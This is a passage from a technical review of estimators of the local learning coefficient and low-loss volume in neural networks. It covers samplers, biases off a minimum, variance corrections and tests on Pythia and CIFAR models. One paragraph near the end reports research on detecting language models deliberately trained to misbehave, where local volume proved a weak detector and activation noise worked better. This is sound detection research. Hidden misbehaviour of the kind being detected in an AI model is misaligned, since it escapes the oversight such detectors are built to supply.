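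Theory gives little support for these samplers. Hitchcock and Hoogland reviewed the theorems that guarantee SGLD converges to the right distribution, and found that they apply only if the gradient doesn't grow too fast far from a minimum. The loss of a linear network with N weight matrices is a polynomial of degree 2N in the weights, so for N > 1 its gradient grows too fast for these theorems. Other results show that the simplest version of the sampler, which uses the full gradient, eventually diverges if the gradient grows faster than linearly.

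This can happen with the loss w⁴, where a step of size s changes w to w(1 − 2s·nβ·w²), plus noise. If s·nβ·w² is greater than 1, the step overshoots the minimum and lands farther from it than it started, and the next step overshoots by more. With a million examples and a step size of 10⁻⁷, this requires |w| to exceed about 12, while typical samples are about 0.04 from the minimum. A run of 50,000 steps will practically never get that far, although an endless run would. This may be why short runs near w* work in practice, but Hitchcock and Hoogland regard the success of local sampling as an open theoretical problem.

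In the absence of a theorem, deep linear networks have been proposed as a benchmark for samplers. The benchmark uses networks of equal width throughout and generates minima with different known LLCs within the same network, so an estimate at one minimum is not compared with a value for the whole model. If a weight matrix is invertible, a smooth change of coordinates merges it with its neighbour, leaving a network with one layer fewer and the same LLC. In a network of ten 100×100 matrices that computes the zero function, the LLC is 5,000 if one matrix is zero and the rest are invertible, 3,750 if two neighbouring matrices are zero and the rest are invertible, and 2,750 if all ten are zero.

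Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with up to about 100 million weights. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, which adjusts each weight's step size according to the typical size of its recent gradients, was the most accurate. This automates the factors that Furman and Lau set by hand, but it treats each weight separately, so it can't correct for steep directions that combine many weights. The benchmark is a reason to prefer this sampler for trained networks, where the curvature also varies a great deal between directions. However, its advantage on polynomial losses may not carry over to other kinds of loss.

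### Networks with activation functions

For networks with activation functions, exact values exist mainly for small or special cases, and upper bounds cover more. The rule that Kurumadani derived for networks with one hidden layer, which gave 5 for a tanh network with one input and 100 hidden units, also gives a bound for several inputs and outputs. Suppose that the network has N inputs, M outputs and H hidden units, and that the true function needs H* of those units. The bound applies at solutions where the incoming and outgoing weights of the redundant units are all zero. Each necessary unit adds (M + N)/2 to it, or half its number of weights. For the redundant units, the rule again counts terms whose orders are those of the non-zero derivatives of the activation function at zero, starting with the lowest order. It counts at most M(H − H*) terms, and their orders can add up to at most N(H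 − H*). There are now several terms of each order, namely M times the number of different products of that many inputs.

For a tanh network with two inputs, one output and 100 hidden units, all of them redundant, the budget is 200. There are 2 items of size 1, 4 of size 3, 6 of size 5, 8 of size 7 and 10 of size 9, which together use up 190. The remaining 10 cover 10/11 of an item of size 11. The total is 30.9 items, and the LLC at the origin is at most half that, or 15.5, although the network has 300 weights. If representing the true function takes three of the units, those three add 4.5 and the other 97 add at most 15.2, so the bound rises to 19.7.

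With one input, the bound equals the exact values already established in other work. With more inputs, it may be too high. For the two 2×2 matrices at the origin, the rule has a budget of 4, a demand of 4 and four items at price 1, so it bounds the LLC by 2. The true value is 3/2. The bound is too high here because the proof uses the loss near points where the incoming weights have the largest possible rank, while rank-1 matrices account for most of the low-loss volume.

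Kurumadani suggests using such bounds to interpret numerical estimates. An estimate of 40 at the origin of the tanh network would indicate an error, but an estimate of 10 could be right or wrong. The bound also depends on high-order derivatives, which have no measurable effect on the loss at realistic sample sizes, so λ̂ could be far below the theoretical LLC even if the sampler makes no mistake.

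Furman and Lau limit their claim to deep linear networks and say that checking the estimator on nonlinear networks will require substantial new mathematics. Their results justify trusting a well-tuned λ̂ when the truth is realizable, the labels are free of noise, the loss is a polynomial and the sampler starts at a minimum. Networks trained on natural data usually meet none of these conditions.

Without a known value, the usual evidence is that repeated estimates agree. *Statistical Learning Analysis of Physics-Informed Neural Networks* (Barajas-Solano, 2026) estimates the LLC of a 20,601-parameter network trained to solve a heat equation, using the No-U-Turn Sampler, a more elaborate method that uses the whole data set. The estimate was about 9.5 across different batch sizes, learning rates and random initializations, even though the weights were very different. This suggests that the solutions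 have similar geometry, at least at the scale of the measurement. That scale was coarse, because with 256 data points nβ is about 46, and with γ = 1 a direction of curvature 0.02 contributes only half its full value. Reducing the assumed noise in the data from 1 to 0.1 made the estimates slightly larger, and at 0.01 they were often negative, although changing the noise only multiplies the loss by a constant and so leaves the theoretical LLC unchanged.

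## Networks that are not at a minimum

The LLC is always positive, so Barajas-Solano's negative estimates can't be close to any true value. They point to a common problem, which is that w* is not the local minimum of the population loss that the definition requires. The sampler can then find nearby weights with lower loss than w*, and the average rise in loss becomes negative. λ̂ is nβ times that average, so it is negative too.

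### Why training ends elsewhere

People often stop training when the loss on held-out data stops improving or the computing budget runs out, and the training loss still has a slope at that point. Longer training with a fixed step size doesn't settle exactly at a minimum either, because each step uses the gradient of a small random batch. This randomness keeps the weights moving around at a loss slightly above the minimum.

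Weight decay adds a penalty α‖w‖² to the loss to keep the weights small, so training approaches a minimum of the sum. For the network abx with true rule y = 6x and α = 0.01, the sum is lowest where a = b and ab = 5.98. At that point the loss is 0.0002 above its minimum, and increasing the weights slightly would lower it.

A cross-entropy training loss may have no minimum. Suppose a classifier has one weight w and gives the correct answer a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−w)) on every training example. The training loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which falls from 0.0067 at w = 5 to 0.000045 at w = 10 but never reaches zero. The same happens in any network that classifies all its training examples correctly, because multiplying its outputs by a constant above 1 lowers the loss further. If the real data contain some ambiguous cases, the population loss may well have a minimum at finite weights, but training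 can move the weights past it.

### What the estimator returns on a slope

Suppose the loss near w* is purely linear, so that moving by x changes it by g·x, where g is the slope. Write t for nβ and h for the localization radius 1/√γ, which is how far the pull lets each weight spread in a flat direction. The sampling density is proportional to

exp(−t g·x − ‖x‖²/(2h²))

This is a Gaussian with variance h² in every direction, centred at −th²g instead of at w*. The average change in loss is therefore −th²‖g‖², and

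λ̂ = −t²h²‖g‖²

The result depends only on the slope, t and γ, so it does not measure degeneracy. For a million examples and γ = 1, t is about 72,400, and a slope of 0.01 gives a result of about −524,000.

Real losses curve, which limits how far the samples slide. If they collect around a nearby minimum, then

λ̂ ≈ (the estimate at that minimum) − t × (the height of w* above it)

In the weight decay example, the height is 0.0002, so λ̂ is about ½ − 14.5 = −14, although the LLC is ½ everywhere on the hyperbola ab = 6. For the one-weight classifier, λ̂ is about −481 at w = 5, −2 at w = 10 and almost zero at w = 20. These three values don't estimate an LLC, because the classifier has no minimum.

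A negative estimate is clearly wrong, but a smaller error is harder to notice. If a network's LLC is 100 and the loss at its weights is 0.001 above the minimum, λ̂ is about 28, which looks like a reasonable estimate for a simpler network.

Lau and colleagues warn that estimates can be negative even at a true minimum if the sampler moves into a region of lower loss. They suggest smaller steps, shorter runs or a stronger pull, although each can also distort the estimate. For difficult cases they recommend a γ between 1 and 10 and smaller steps over a longer run.

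In their experiments on the image classifier ResNet18, they removed negative estimates and diverging runs by hand, and they report that such cases were rare. But if the estimates were negative because the networks' loss was above the minimum, the remaining estimates may have a smaller error of the same kind. Some of these networks were also trained with an explicit penalty on the weights, which the sampler left out of the loss. The trained weights were therefore on a slope of the sampled loss even if training had converged, and a stronger penalty can make that slope steeper. A lower λ̂ under stronger regularization could come partly from this slope.

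Including the penalty in the sampled loss would make the trained weights a minimum, but it would also change the degeneracy. With the penalty, abx has two isolated minima instead of the hyperbola of minima, and the LLC at each is 1 rather than ½.

Another option is to replace the loss. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (Scherlis and Belrose, 2025) uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outputs of the trained network and those of networks with nearby weights. This divergence, like the behavioral loss of Bushnaq and colleagues, is never negative and is zero at the trained weights, so every network is at a minimum of it. For the one-weight classifier at w = 5, the replacement changes λ̂ from −481 to 0.50. The new value describes how many nearby weights compute nearly the same function, and it does not depend on the correct answers.

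### Variance in place of a reference loss

The reference loss L_n(w*) is what makes λ̂ negative, and Imai (2019), in *Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds*, proposed an estimator that doesn't use it:

λ̂_V = t² · Var[L_n(w)]

where the variance is over the sampled parameters. Near a minimum, the average excess loss is about λ/t. A standard identity says that the derivative of the average loss with respect to t is minus the variance of the loss. The derivative of λ/t is −λ/t², so the variance is λ/t², and multiplying by t² gives λ. Adding a constant to the loss doesn't change its variance, so the height of the minimum is irrelevant. Watanabe had already proposed comparing the average loss at two values of β, which also removes the reference. Imai's formula is the limit as the two values meet, and it needs only one sampling run.

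Imai tested the estimator on the three-parameter mixture of two Gaussians, whose learning coefficient is exactly 0.75. Over 1,000 simulated data sets of each size, the average estimate was 0.835 for 50 examples and 0.764 for 1,000. The standard deviation was about 0.14 at both sizes, as expected if the variance shrinks only as 1/log n. Averaging over many data sets reduces the variance faster, but requires a known distribution to simulate from.

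On a slope, the variance-based estimator fails in the opposite direction. The loss g·x varies because the samples do, with variance h²‖g‖², so the estimate is +t²h²‖g‖². Cai (2026), in *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes*, derives both results and a general formula for a slope combined with curvature. For a million examples and γ = 1, it gives these contributions from one direction:

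| Slope | Curvature | Average-based λ̂ | Variance-based λ̂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1 | −3.1 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 0 | −524,000 | 524,000 |
| 0.00001 | 0 | −0.52 | 0.52 |

The variance-based estimate is correct in directions where the loss curves strongly, because the samples collect at the bottom. In other directions, a slope of only 0.00001 looks like ordinary curvature, and the error is hard to notice because the estimate isn't negative.

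### Noise from small batches

When the sampler measures the loss on small batches, the variance of the measured losses is the variance of the true loss plus the variance of the batch noise, and the estimator multiplies both by t².

Cai's correction evaluates each sampled weight setting on N fresh batches and averages the losses. The spread of the N losses shows how noisy their average is, and subtracting this noise variance leaves the variation between weight settings. Cai proves that the corrected variance is unbiased for any path the sampler takes, provided that the evaluation batches aren't used to move the sampler. The correction doesn't fix errors in the path itself, such as those from large steps or short runs.

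Two small losses, u² and u²v², served as a check. Both have an LLC of ½, and Cai added a hidden constant and artificial noise to each, with t = 10,000 and h = 2:

| Method | u² | u²v² |
|---|---|---|
| Average loss, true minimum known | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Average loss, lowest observed loss as reference | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| Variance, uncorrected | 6.8 | 6.7 |
| Variance, corrected | 0.58 ± 0.04 | 0.43 ± 0.10 |

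The noise should add 6.25 to the uncorrected variance, which matches the table. The corrected values are close to what an accurate sampler would return at these settings. For u² that is 0.55, including the effect of the step size, and for u²v² it is 0.42, where the multiplicity of 2 lowers the result. The sampler used exact gradients here, which it wouldn't have in a large network.

### Five networks trained on handwritten digits

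Cai then trained five small ReLU networks on MNIST, a data set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits, for 100 epochs (passes through the data). Five formulas gave five different curves from the same samples. The table shows averages over the five networks.

| Epoch | λ̂, checkpoint's own loss as reference | Lowest loss on the path as reference | Lowest loss around the final network as reference | Variance, uncorrected | Variance, corrected |
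|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3,161 | 235 | 4,323 | 3,084 | 1,385 |
| 40 | 253 | 117 | 503 | 801 | 180 |
| 100 | 373 | 91 | 91 | 559 | 228 |

The usual λ̂ was negative until epoch 8 and rose over training, but it fell when computed with a different reference loss. In all five networks, the variance corrected for batch noise reached a minimum between epochs 37 and 49 and then rose by 28 to 39 per cent. The uncorrected variance kept falling because batch noise decreased by more than the corrected variance rose. Batch noise made up 77.5 per cent of the uncorrected variance at epoch 40 and 59 per cent at epoch 100.

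Cai repeated the measurement at epochs 1, 40 and 100 with half, twice and four times the original localization radius. The corrected variance fell and then rose in 19 of the 20 combinations of network and radius. The exception was at the largest radius, where the uncorrected variance also rose on average, so the two curves differ most clearly at small radii.

The rise is probably unrelated to degeneracy. When Cai subtracted the linear part of the loss from the samples, the late rise remained in only 3 of the 20 combinations. The subtraction doesn't cleanly isolate curvature, because the linear part and the remainder were strongly correlated. Cai therefore describes the corrected variance as a diagnostic at a given radius. The radius was also proportional to the typical size of the weights. If the weights grew by roughly 20 per cent between epochs 40 and 100, the larger radius alone could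 account for the rise.

The evidence comes from one author and one small architecture. The correction also saved little computation here. Each evaluation used 32,768 images (512 batches of 64), and using the full training set of 60,000 would have removed the batch noise with less than twice the computation.

### How the settings change the result

In the MNIST experiment, repeatedly doubling the radius raised the corrected variance at epoch 40 from 65 to 180, 463 and then 840. These differences are much larger than the late rise of 48 at the main radius. The radius mattered even for u²v². Cai's sampler was pulled towards (0.2, 0.2), which isn't a minimum, and gave 1.73 instead of ½ at a radius of 0.05, but stayed near 0.45 at radii from 1 to 50.

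The step size also affects the estimates. For u², if a is the step size multiplied by t, the average-based estimate is approximately ½/(1 − a) and the variance-based estimate is approximately ½/(1 − a)². With a = 0.1, these are 0.56 and 0.62.

The inverse temperature β controls how much fine detail in the loss affects λ̂. If the network's loss is 0.001 above the minimum, lowering β so that t falls from 72,400 to 1,000 reduces the resulting error in λ̂ from 72 to 1. But it also raises γ/t, the curvature below which λ̂ discounts a direction, from about 0.00001 to 0.001, so it hides small curvatures as well as small slopes.

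Chen and Murfet (2025), in *Modes of Sequence Models and Learning Coefficients*, decompose the distribution of text into patterns, called modes, and order them by size. Under assumptions about how weakly the network's gradients respond to small modes, they prove that the estimate λ̂ is insensitive to modes below a threshold. The estimate then describes the loss for an "effective" distribution without those modes. A network that hasn't learned some rare patterns isn't at a minimum of the population loss, but it may be close to a minimum of the loss for the effective distribution. This could explain why estimates for such networks are often stable.

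### A measurement or an estimate

One can interpret λ̂ as a measure of how the loss responds to perturbations of the size that t and γ allow. This interpretation doesn't require the network to be at a minimum or any limit to be taken. Scherlis and Belrose likewise care about the volume at every tolerance, not just its exponent as the tolerance goes to zero. But a value of λ̂ then has meaning only for the settings and parametrization used to obtain it.

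The alternative is to interpret λ̂ as an estimate of the theoretical LLC. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* takes this view and stresses that the target is an invariant of the population loss. The theorems about code length and free energy concern that target. Without a target, an estimate could not be wrong, and there would be no reason to prefer 253 to −3,161, or either to the values from other reference losses. The accurate results for deep linear networks support this interpretation at or very near a true minimum.

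In the middle of training, the theoretical LLC usually doesn't exist, so only the first interpretation is available. Chen and Murfet propose a compromise in which λ̂ estimates the LLC for the effective distribution. But that distribution depends on β, and nobody can independently check that the network is at a minimum for it.

For a finished network, one can test whether the second interpretation is plausible by varying t and γ. In a direction without curvature, doubling t quadruples the contribution of a slope, and doubling γ halves it. Where the loss curves strongly, doubling t doubles the error from the height above the minimum. An LLC estimate should stay nearly constant under the same changes, at least at scales where the volume law holds.

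## Compression and volume measurements in trained networks

Deep linear networks have a formula for the LLC that λ̂ can be checked against, but language models do not, so Urdshals and colleagues tested λ̂ indirectly. If the LLC measures how precisely one must specify a network's weights, networks with a higher λ̂ should be harder to compress. They tested this on Pythia models with between 14 million and 6.9 billion weights. The research group EleutherAI trained these models on the same text in the same order and published checkpoints, the weights saved at many points during training. Urdshals and colleagues used checkpoints from step 2,000 to step 90,000 and left out later ones because the original training runs appeared to become unstable.

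### How they scored compressibility

Urdshals and colleagues mainly used quantization, which rounds every weight to one of a few allowed values so that it takes fewer bits to store. The allowed values are evenly spaced between −m and m and include zero, and weights outside this range are rounded to the nearer endpoint. With m = 1 and the setting n_q = 8, the values are −1, −⅔, −⅓, 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1, and each weight takes log₂ 8 = 3 bits. For each n_q, they searched for the m that gave the lowest loss after rounding.

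The score is the critical n_q, the smallest n_q at which rounding raises the loss by no more than ε = 0.5. This value of ε was chosen because the curves of loss against n_q bend sharply around there. The tolerance is generous, since a rise of 0.5 cuts the geometric mean probability that the model gives to the correct next token by 39 per cent.

They applied the same threshold to other kinds of damage:

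- Factorization replaces a weight matrix by a product of narrower ones that keeps only its largest singular values. A 1,000×1,000 matrix cut down to 100 singular values takes 200,100 numbers instead of a million. The score is the fraction of the model's parameters left when the loss has risen by 0.5.
- For Gaussian noise, the score is the standard deviation σ at which the loss has risen by 0.5. The noise was either the same size for every weight or proportional to the weight.
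- Pruning sets the weight matrices of randomly chosen attention heads to zero. The remaining weights then train for another 1,000 steps, at a tenth of the original learning rate.

The LLC estimates used SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning, the sampler that did best in Hitchcock and Hoogland's benchmark. The settings were γ = 300 and nβ = 30, with four runs of 200 steps each, or 100 steps for models with a billion weights or more. One estimate for the largest model took about 3.5 hours on a data-centre GPU.

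### Results by method

| Method | Score | Change in the score as λ̂ rises |
|---|---|---|
| Quantization, best m | critical n_q | rises, close to a straight line over much of training |
| Quantization, m = largest weight | critical n_q | rises, but straight lines fit less well |
| Factorization | fraction of parameters left | mostly rises; levels off late in training for the 6.9-billion model |
| Noise proportional to each weight | critical σ | mostly falls |
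| Equal noise for every weight | critical σ | no simple relation |
| Pruning of attention heads | none | loss curves too rugged for a comparison |

Most of these results agree with the prediction that a higher λ̂ means less tolerance for compression. Factorization is not very informative for the smallest models, because most of their weights are in the embedding and unembedding matrices, which were not factorized. The levelling off in the 6.9-billion-parameter model may come from the loss threshold of 0.5, since late in training its loss curves bend at a rise of 1 to 1.5. For the other models, other thresholds gave similar curves.

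The quantization result is the strongest. For each model, Urdshals and colleagues fitted a straight line to critical n_q against λ̂, with an R² of about 0.98 or more. However, the fits leave out some checkpoints, and the paper gives no rule for choosing them. If the choice depended on how close a checkpoint lay to the line, the R² values overstate the agreement. At step 90,000, rounding failed for the smallest models, with 14 and 70 million weights, and λ̂ for the 14-million model was very large, which Urdshals and colleagues attribute to unstable training.

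Their volume argument predicts that the number of bits per weight, log₂ n_q, is linear in the LLC, so n_q itself should grow exponentially rather than linearly. A good linear fit can't distinguish the two, because a straight line would still have an R² of 0.99 if n_q grew exponentially and doubled over the range.

The size of the predicted effect is a bigger problem. The formula gives (λ(w*)/d) log₂(1/ε) bits per weight, which is λ(w*)/d at ε = 0.5. The estimates for Pythia were in the hundreds. An LLC of 500 in a model with 6.9 billion weights would mean 0.00000007 bits per weight, while the coarsest grid this scheme allows takes 2 bits. Adding 100 to the LLC would change the requirement by about a hundred-millionth of a bit per weight, so the predicted line would look horizontal on any plot. Either λ̂ is far too low, or the slope that Urdshals and colleagues found comes from something else,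 perhaps the constant factor in the volume law, which their formula drops and which can change during training. They list the small estimates among the problems with current practice.

### Model size, training time, loss and curvature

Model size can't explain the correlation within one model, because the number of weights is the same at every checkpoint. Comparisons between models are less reliable. The sampler's step size was more than 300 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest, and the runs were shorter, so the sampler may have come closer to equilibrium for some models than for others. Urdshals and colleagues therefore compare checkpoints of a single model with fixed sampler settings, hypothesizing that the settings don't distort such comparisons.

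Training time is a serious alternative explanation for the correlation between λ̂ and critical n_q. In all but the three smallest models, λ̂ rises smoothly with the training step, and Urdshals and colleagues report that critical n_q looks much the same plotted against either one. The correlation therefore isn't evidence that λ̂ predicts compressibility better than the step count does. Researchers also already knew, without using the LLC, that later checkpoints are harder to quantize. The scaling studies that Urdshals and colleagues cite include "Low-bit quantization favors undertrained LLMs" (Ouyang et al., 2024).

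Compressibility and λ̂ both depend on the checkpoint's loss. The threshold of 0.5 is measured from that loss, so an untrained network would pass at any n_q, because rounding can't make its predictions much worse. λ̂ is also an average rise in loss, so it should be low for the same reason. This dependence could be part of what complexity means, since a network that has learned more about text should need a longer description. But then the training loss, which takes very little compute to measure, might track compressibility just as well, and nobody ran that comparison.

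Urdshals and colleagues also did not measure anything based on the Hessian, although a simple argument links curvature to rounding. If neighbouring grid values are Δ apart, the rounding error of a weight is spread about evenly between −Δ/2 and Δ/2, so its variance is Δ²/12. For a quadratic loss, the average rise is half the Hessian trace times this variance:

average rise ≈ tr(H) Δ²/24

Setting the rise equal to ε and using Δ = m/(n_q/2 − 1) gives

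critical n_q ≈ 2 + 2m √(tr(H)/(24ε))

By this formula, critical n_q grows during training if the weights spread out or the minimum gets sharper, even if degeneracy stays the same. A loss rise of 0.5 may be too large for the quadratic approximation, but m and the Hessian trace are still natural baselines.

The Hessian may have entered through λ̂ anyway. On a quadratic loss, λ̂ is half of MacKay's count at the scale γ/(nβ), which is here 300/30 = 10:

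λ̂ = ½ Σ hᵢ/(hᵢ + 10)

A direction with curvature hᵢ well below 10 contributes about hᵢ/20 to λ̂. If most of the curvature lies in such directions, λ̂ is roughly the Hessian trace divided by 20, and the Pythia experiment mainly relates sharpness to rounding error. The noise test is some evidence against this reading. If both λ̂ and the noise tolerance depended only on the trace, the critical σ for equal noise would have been √(2ε/tr(H)) and would have fallen steadily as λ̂ rose, but this was the test that showed no simple relation. Urdshals and colleagues suspect that changes in the size of the weights are the cause, but such changes wouldn't disturb a relation that depends only on the trace.

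Checkpoints with higher λ̂ were harder to compress. The opposite result would have cast doubt on either the estimator or the interpretation of the LLC as a code length. The experiment also shows that an estimate from only 100 or 200 sampling steps isn't just noise in a model with billions of weights. But an estimate that tracked sharpness, or one that was wrong by a constant factor, could produce the same straight lines. Urdshals and colleagues call the result an independent check on the estimates, but it checks their order within a training run, not their values. Loss, training time and λ̂ all change together along a training run, so separating them requires networks trained for the purpose.

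### Estimating the volume directly

Scherlis and Belrose measured low-loss volume itself rather than its exponent. Their "local volume" is the probability that a network with random initial weights already behaves like a given trained one, computed as the share of the initialization distribution, usually a Gaussian, that lies in a region around the trained weights.

Their region consists of weights that give nearly the same outputs as the trained network, with an average Kullback–Leibler divergence below a cutoff, usually 0.01. It includes only weights that one can reach from the trained network in a straight line without crossing the cutoff. The method picks a random direction, finds the distance r at which the divergence reaches the cutoff, and repeats this for 100 or more directions. If every point counted equally, the volume would be

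volume = constant × average of r^d

where the constant depends only on d. The Gaussian version weights each point by its probability under the initialization distribution. Without this weighting, the volume can be infinite. In a set of handwritten digits, for instance, some pixels are always blank, so the weights attached to them can take any value.

This average is correct in principle, but rare directions dominate it. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with half of its semi-axes equal to 1 and half equal to 0.01. Nearly every random direction has some component along the short axes, which makes r about 0.014. The ellipsoid has the same volume as a ball of radius 0.1, the geometric mean of its semi-axes, so the estimate is too small by a factor of about 7 to the power of 1,000, or some 850 orders of magnitude. Large overestimates are practically impossible, since an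 unbiased, non-negative estimator exceeds the truth by a factor k with probability at most 1/k. Scherlis and Belrose therefore treat every result as a lower bound and prefer the version of the method that gives the largest estimate.

To raise the bound, they sample flat directions more often and correct for the extra sampling. They tested several ways of identifying flat directions on a classifier with 4,810 weights. To their surprise, the full Hessian of the divergence was hardly better than no guide, while its diagonal alone, or the running averages of squared gradients that the Adam optimizer keeps, did much better. One explanation they suggest is that the directions with the least curvature at the trained weights are not quite the directions in which the region extends furthest. That would make the Hessian a poor guide even at a divergence of 0.01, but they can't say why using only its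 diagonal helps.

### What they found

The estimated probability of drawing the Pythia model with 31 million weights at random is one in 10 to the power of 360 million. The negative base-2 logarithm of this probability is a description length of about 39 bits per weight. Ordinary 32-bit storage is shorter, so this can't be the shortest description of the network. The volume estimate may be much too low, or the trained weights may lie far out in the tails of the initialization distribution.

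During training, the model's local volume dropped quickly at first and then fell smoothly. This matches the rise in λ̂ in the larger Pythia models, but the match has the same weakness as evidence, because any quantity that changes steadily during training would also match.

Comparing networks that generalize well with ones that generalize badly is more informative. Scherlis and Belrose trained an image classifier with 3.4 million weights normally on CIFAR-10. They also trained a "poisoned" version, with an extra loss term that rewarded wrong answers on a separate set of images. Both reached a low training loss, but the poisoned network did worse on new images. It also had a smaller local volume at the end of training, as they had predicted. The volumes differed even when measured on ordinary training images, on which the two networks behaved alike.

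For much of training, however, the poisoned network had the larger volume. Its volume fell below the unpoisoned network's only around step 30,000, when the loss on ordinary new images and the loss on the separate "poison" images moved far apart. Scherlis and Belrose explain that the extra term at first only slowed learning. Volume thus reflects how much a network has learned as well as how badly it has overfitted. Poisoning is an unusual kind of overfitting because it forces the network to store a second set of answers, so networks that generalize badly for ordinary reasons may differ less in volume.

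### Volume against exponent

Scherlis and Belrose measure volume instead of the LLC partly because an exponent doesn't determine which of two networks has the larger volume at a given tolerance. They add that their approach needs no ad hoc term to keep a sampler near w* and takes few samples, whereas SGLD needs many epochs to equilibrate.

The argument about tolerance is sound, and the paper's measurements support it. In the 31-million-parameter model, the volume scaled roughly as ε^(d/2) as the cutoff ε varied, which here is ε^(15.5 million). At ε = 0.01, this factor accounts for 31 million of the 360 million orders of magnitude. The rest comes from the constant factor, which the LLC does not measure.

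This method still depends on how locality is defined. The Gaussian and the straight-line rule replace the pull γ in keeping the measurement local, and both affect the result. For the network abx with true rule y = 6x, the low-loss strip along the hyperbola ab = 6 has an area proportional to ε^(1/2). A straight line from (2, 3) stays inside the curved strip for a distance of at most order ε^(1/4), so the area the method can count is proportional to ε^(3/4). In a curved valley, the volume the method counts therefore has a higher exponent than the LLC.

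The exponent of d/2 also calls for caution. It would mean that the trained networks are not degenerate at all, which no published LLC measurement has found. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that the cause is their use of the divergence instead of the loss, or the Gaussian weighting, but the estimator is a simpler explanation. If the divergence is quadratic, the distance r is proportional to √ε in every direction that isn't perfectly flat, so each sample of r^d scales as ε^(d/2). This holds even if 90 per cent of the axes are flat and the true exponent is d/20, because a random direction almost never lies entirely within the flat ones. The Gaussian weighting changes this only when r is large, and it can't raise the true exponent because it is almost constant near the trained weights. The measured slope therefore shows that the divergence is nearly quadratic along the sampled lines, but it doesn't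 measure how degenerate the network is.

The two approaches also examine the Pythia models at very different distances from the trained weights:

| | Estimated LLC | Local volume |
|---|---|---|
| What must stay low | loss on the data | divergence from the trained network's outputs |
| What keeps it local | pull towards w*, γ = 300 | straight lines and the initialization distribution |
| Scale | nβ = 30 | divergence below 0.01 |
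| Typical result | hundreds | one in 10 to the power of 360 million (31-million model) |
| Known weakness | depends on the settings; short runs | lower bound on the volume, by an unknown margin |

Since λ̂ is nβ times the average rise in loss, an estimate of 300 with nβ = 30 means that the sampled networks had a loss 10 higher than the trained one, on average. Scherlis and Belrose call a cutoff of 10 fairly extreme, because it corresponds to guessing uniformly among more than 20,000 words. Even an estimate of 100 implies a rise of 3.3, more than six times the compression threshold and over 300 times their usual cutoff. At these settings, λ̂ is measured on networks that have lost much of what they learned in training. It may still be useful for ranking checkpoints, but the measurement is far from the small-ε limit in the definition of the LLC.

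### Other tests with pruning and noise

Some experiments suggest that a network can resist one kind of damage but not another, whereas both measurements assume that different kinds of damage reveal a single level of robustness. None of these experiments reports an LLC. The associative memory (a network that stores patterns and recalls them) in *Quantization robustness from dense representations of sparse functions* (2026) withstands quantization but is sensitive to pruning. *Robustness in sparse artificial neural networks trained with adaptive topology* (2026) compares two methods for training networks that have only a fraction of the possible connections. Networks trained with RLR were slightly more resistant to random noise in the weights and less affected by the removal of small weights, while those trained with CH3L3 were more resistant to random shuffling of the weights on three of four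 data sets. No single number, whether an LLC, a volume or a Hessian trace, could rank these networks correctly for every test.

*Hessian-aware Training for Enhancing DNNs Resilience to Parameter Corruptions* (2025) found that small image classifiers trained with a method that uses the Hessian to control curvature kept their accuracy better under pruning than ordinarily trained ones. They were also more accurate overall after quantization, although both kinds matched their unquantized versions down to 4 bits. Because this experiment intervened on training, it is stronger evidence for curvature than the correlational Pythia experiment is for the LLC.

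EleutherAI later tested whether local volume can detect unusual behaviour, using a benchmark of language models that had been deliberately trained to misbehave, and described the results in a blog post. It expected these models' behaviour to change more under weight noise, which would mean a smaller volume. On average it changed slightly less, and volume was a mediocre detector whether a small or a large value was taken as the sign of misbehaviour. Adding random noise to the models' internal activations did separate the misbehaving models from the others.

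A second task was to flag anomalous inputs. Each method's score was the probability that it ranked a random anomalous input above a random normal one, so random guessing would score 0.5. Treating inputs with a small local volume as anomalous scored 0.38, while the best method in the comparison scored 0.76. EleutherAI had also got negative results when it used local volume to study which functions an architecture favours, and it has no current plans to continue this research.

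## Training experiments that vary one setting

Training several networks that differ in only one setting, such as the learning rate, shows what affects λ̂ more clearly than comparing checkpoints from a single run. Lau and colleagues did this with ResNet18 on CIFAR-10. They had no true LLC values to check λ̂ against, so they compared it only between networks that differed in one setting.

### Learning rate, batch size and momentum

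Lau and colleagues varied three settings of stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The learning rate sets the size of the steps, the batch size is the number of images used to compute each gradient, and momentum is the fraction of each step that carries over into the next.

| Setting varied | Values | Held fixed | Training steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.005 to 0.2 | batch size 512, no momentum | 30,000 |
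| Batch size | 16 to 1,024 | learning rate 0.01, no momentum | 100,000 |
| Momentum | 0 to 0.9 | learning rate 0.05, batch size 512 | 20,000 |

Lau and colleagues ran each configuration with five random seeds. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and higher momentum were all associated with lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, although the training loss fell to about zero in most runs. The results for learning rate and batch size were similar when they repeated those experiments with a momentum of 0.9.

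One calibration run per series determined the sampler settings for every network in that series. The sampler used a step size of 2 × 10⁻⁷, batches of 2,048 images and γ = 1. It ran for 2,500 or 3,000 steps, and only the last tenth of the steps counted toward the estimate. Lau and colleagues say that removing diverging runs and negative estimates only widened the error bars, but the removal could also bias a comparison if failures were more common at one end of a series.

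Varying the learning rate, batch size and momentum doesn't provide three independent tests. With momentum 0.9, a steady gradient builds up to steps ten times as large as without momentum, so raising momentum acts much like raising the learning rate. Smaller batches and larger steps both make training noisier, so a single mechanism could explain all three results.

One such mechanism is a lower training loss, because losses that all look like zero on a plot can differ by factors of ten. A classifier that gives the right answer a probability of 0.99 has a loss of about 0.01 on that example, and at 0.999 the loss is about 0.001. The curvature of the cross-entropy with respect to the network's output shrinks by nearly the same factor. The network with the lowest learning rate took steps a fortieth the size of those taken at the highest, so it may have ended with a higher loss and more curvature.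 This explanation fits the batch-size series less well. Those networks all took the same number of steps, and the ones with the largest batches had a higher λ̂ than the ones with the smallest, despite seeing 64 times as many images.

Such differences in curvature would have affected λ̂. For 50,000 training images and the usual β, nβ is about 4,600. After 3,000 steps of this size, a direction with curvature 0.25 has reached only about half its full contribution to λ̂, and much flatter directions contribute in proportion to their curvature. λ̂ therefore partly measured the Hessian trace, and we can't tell from the results whether the trace alone would have ordered the networks equally well.

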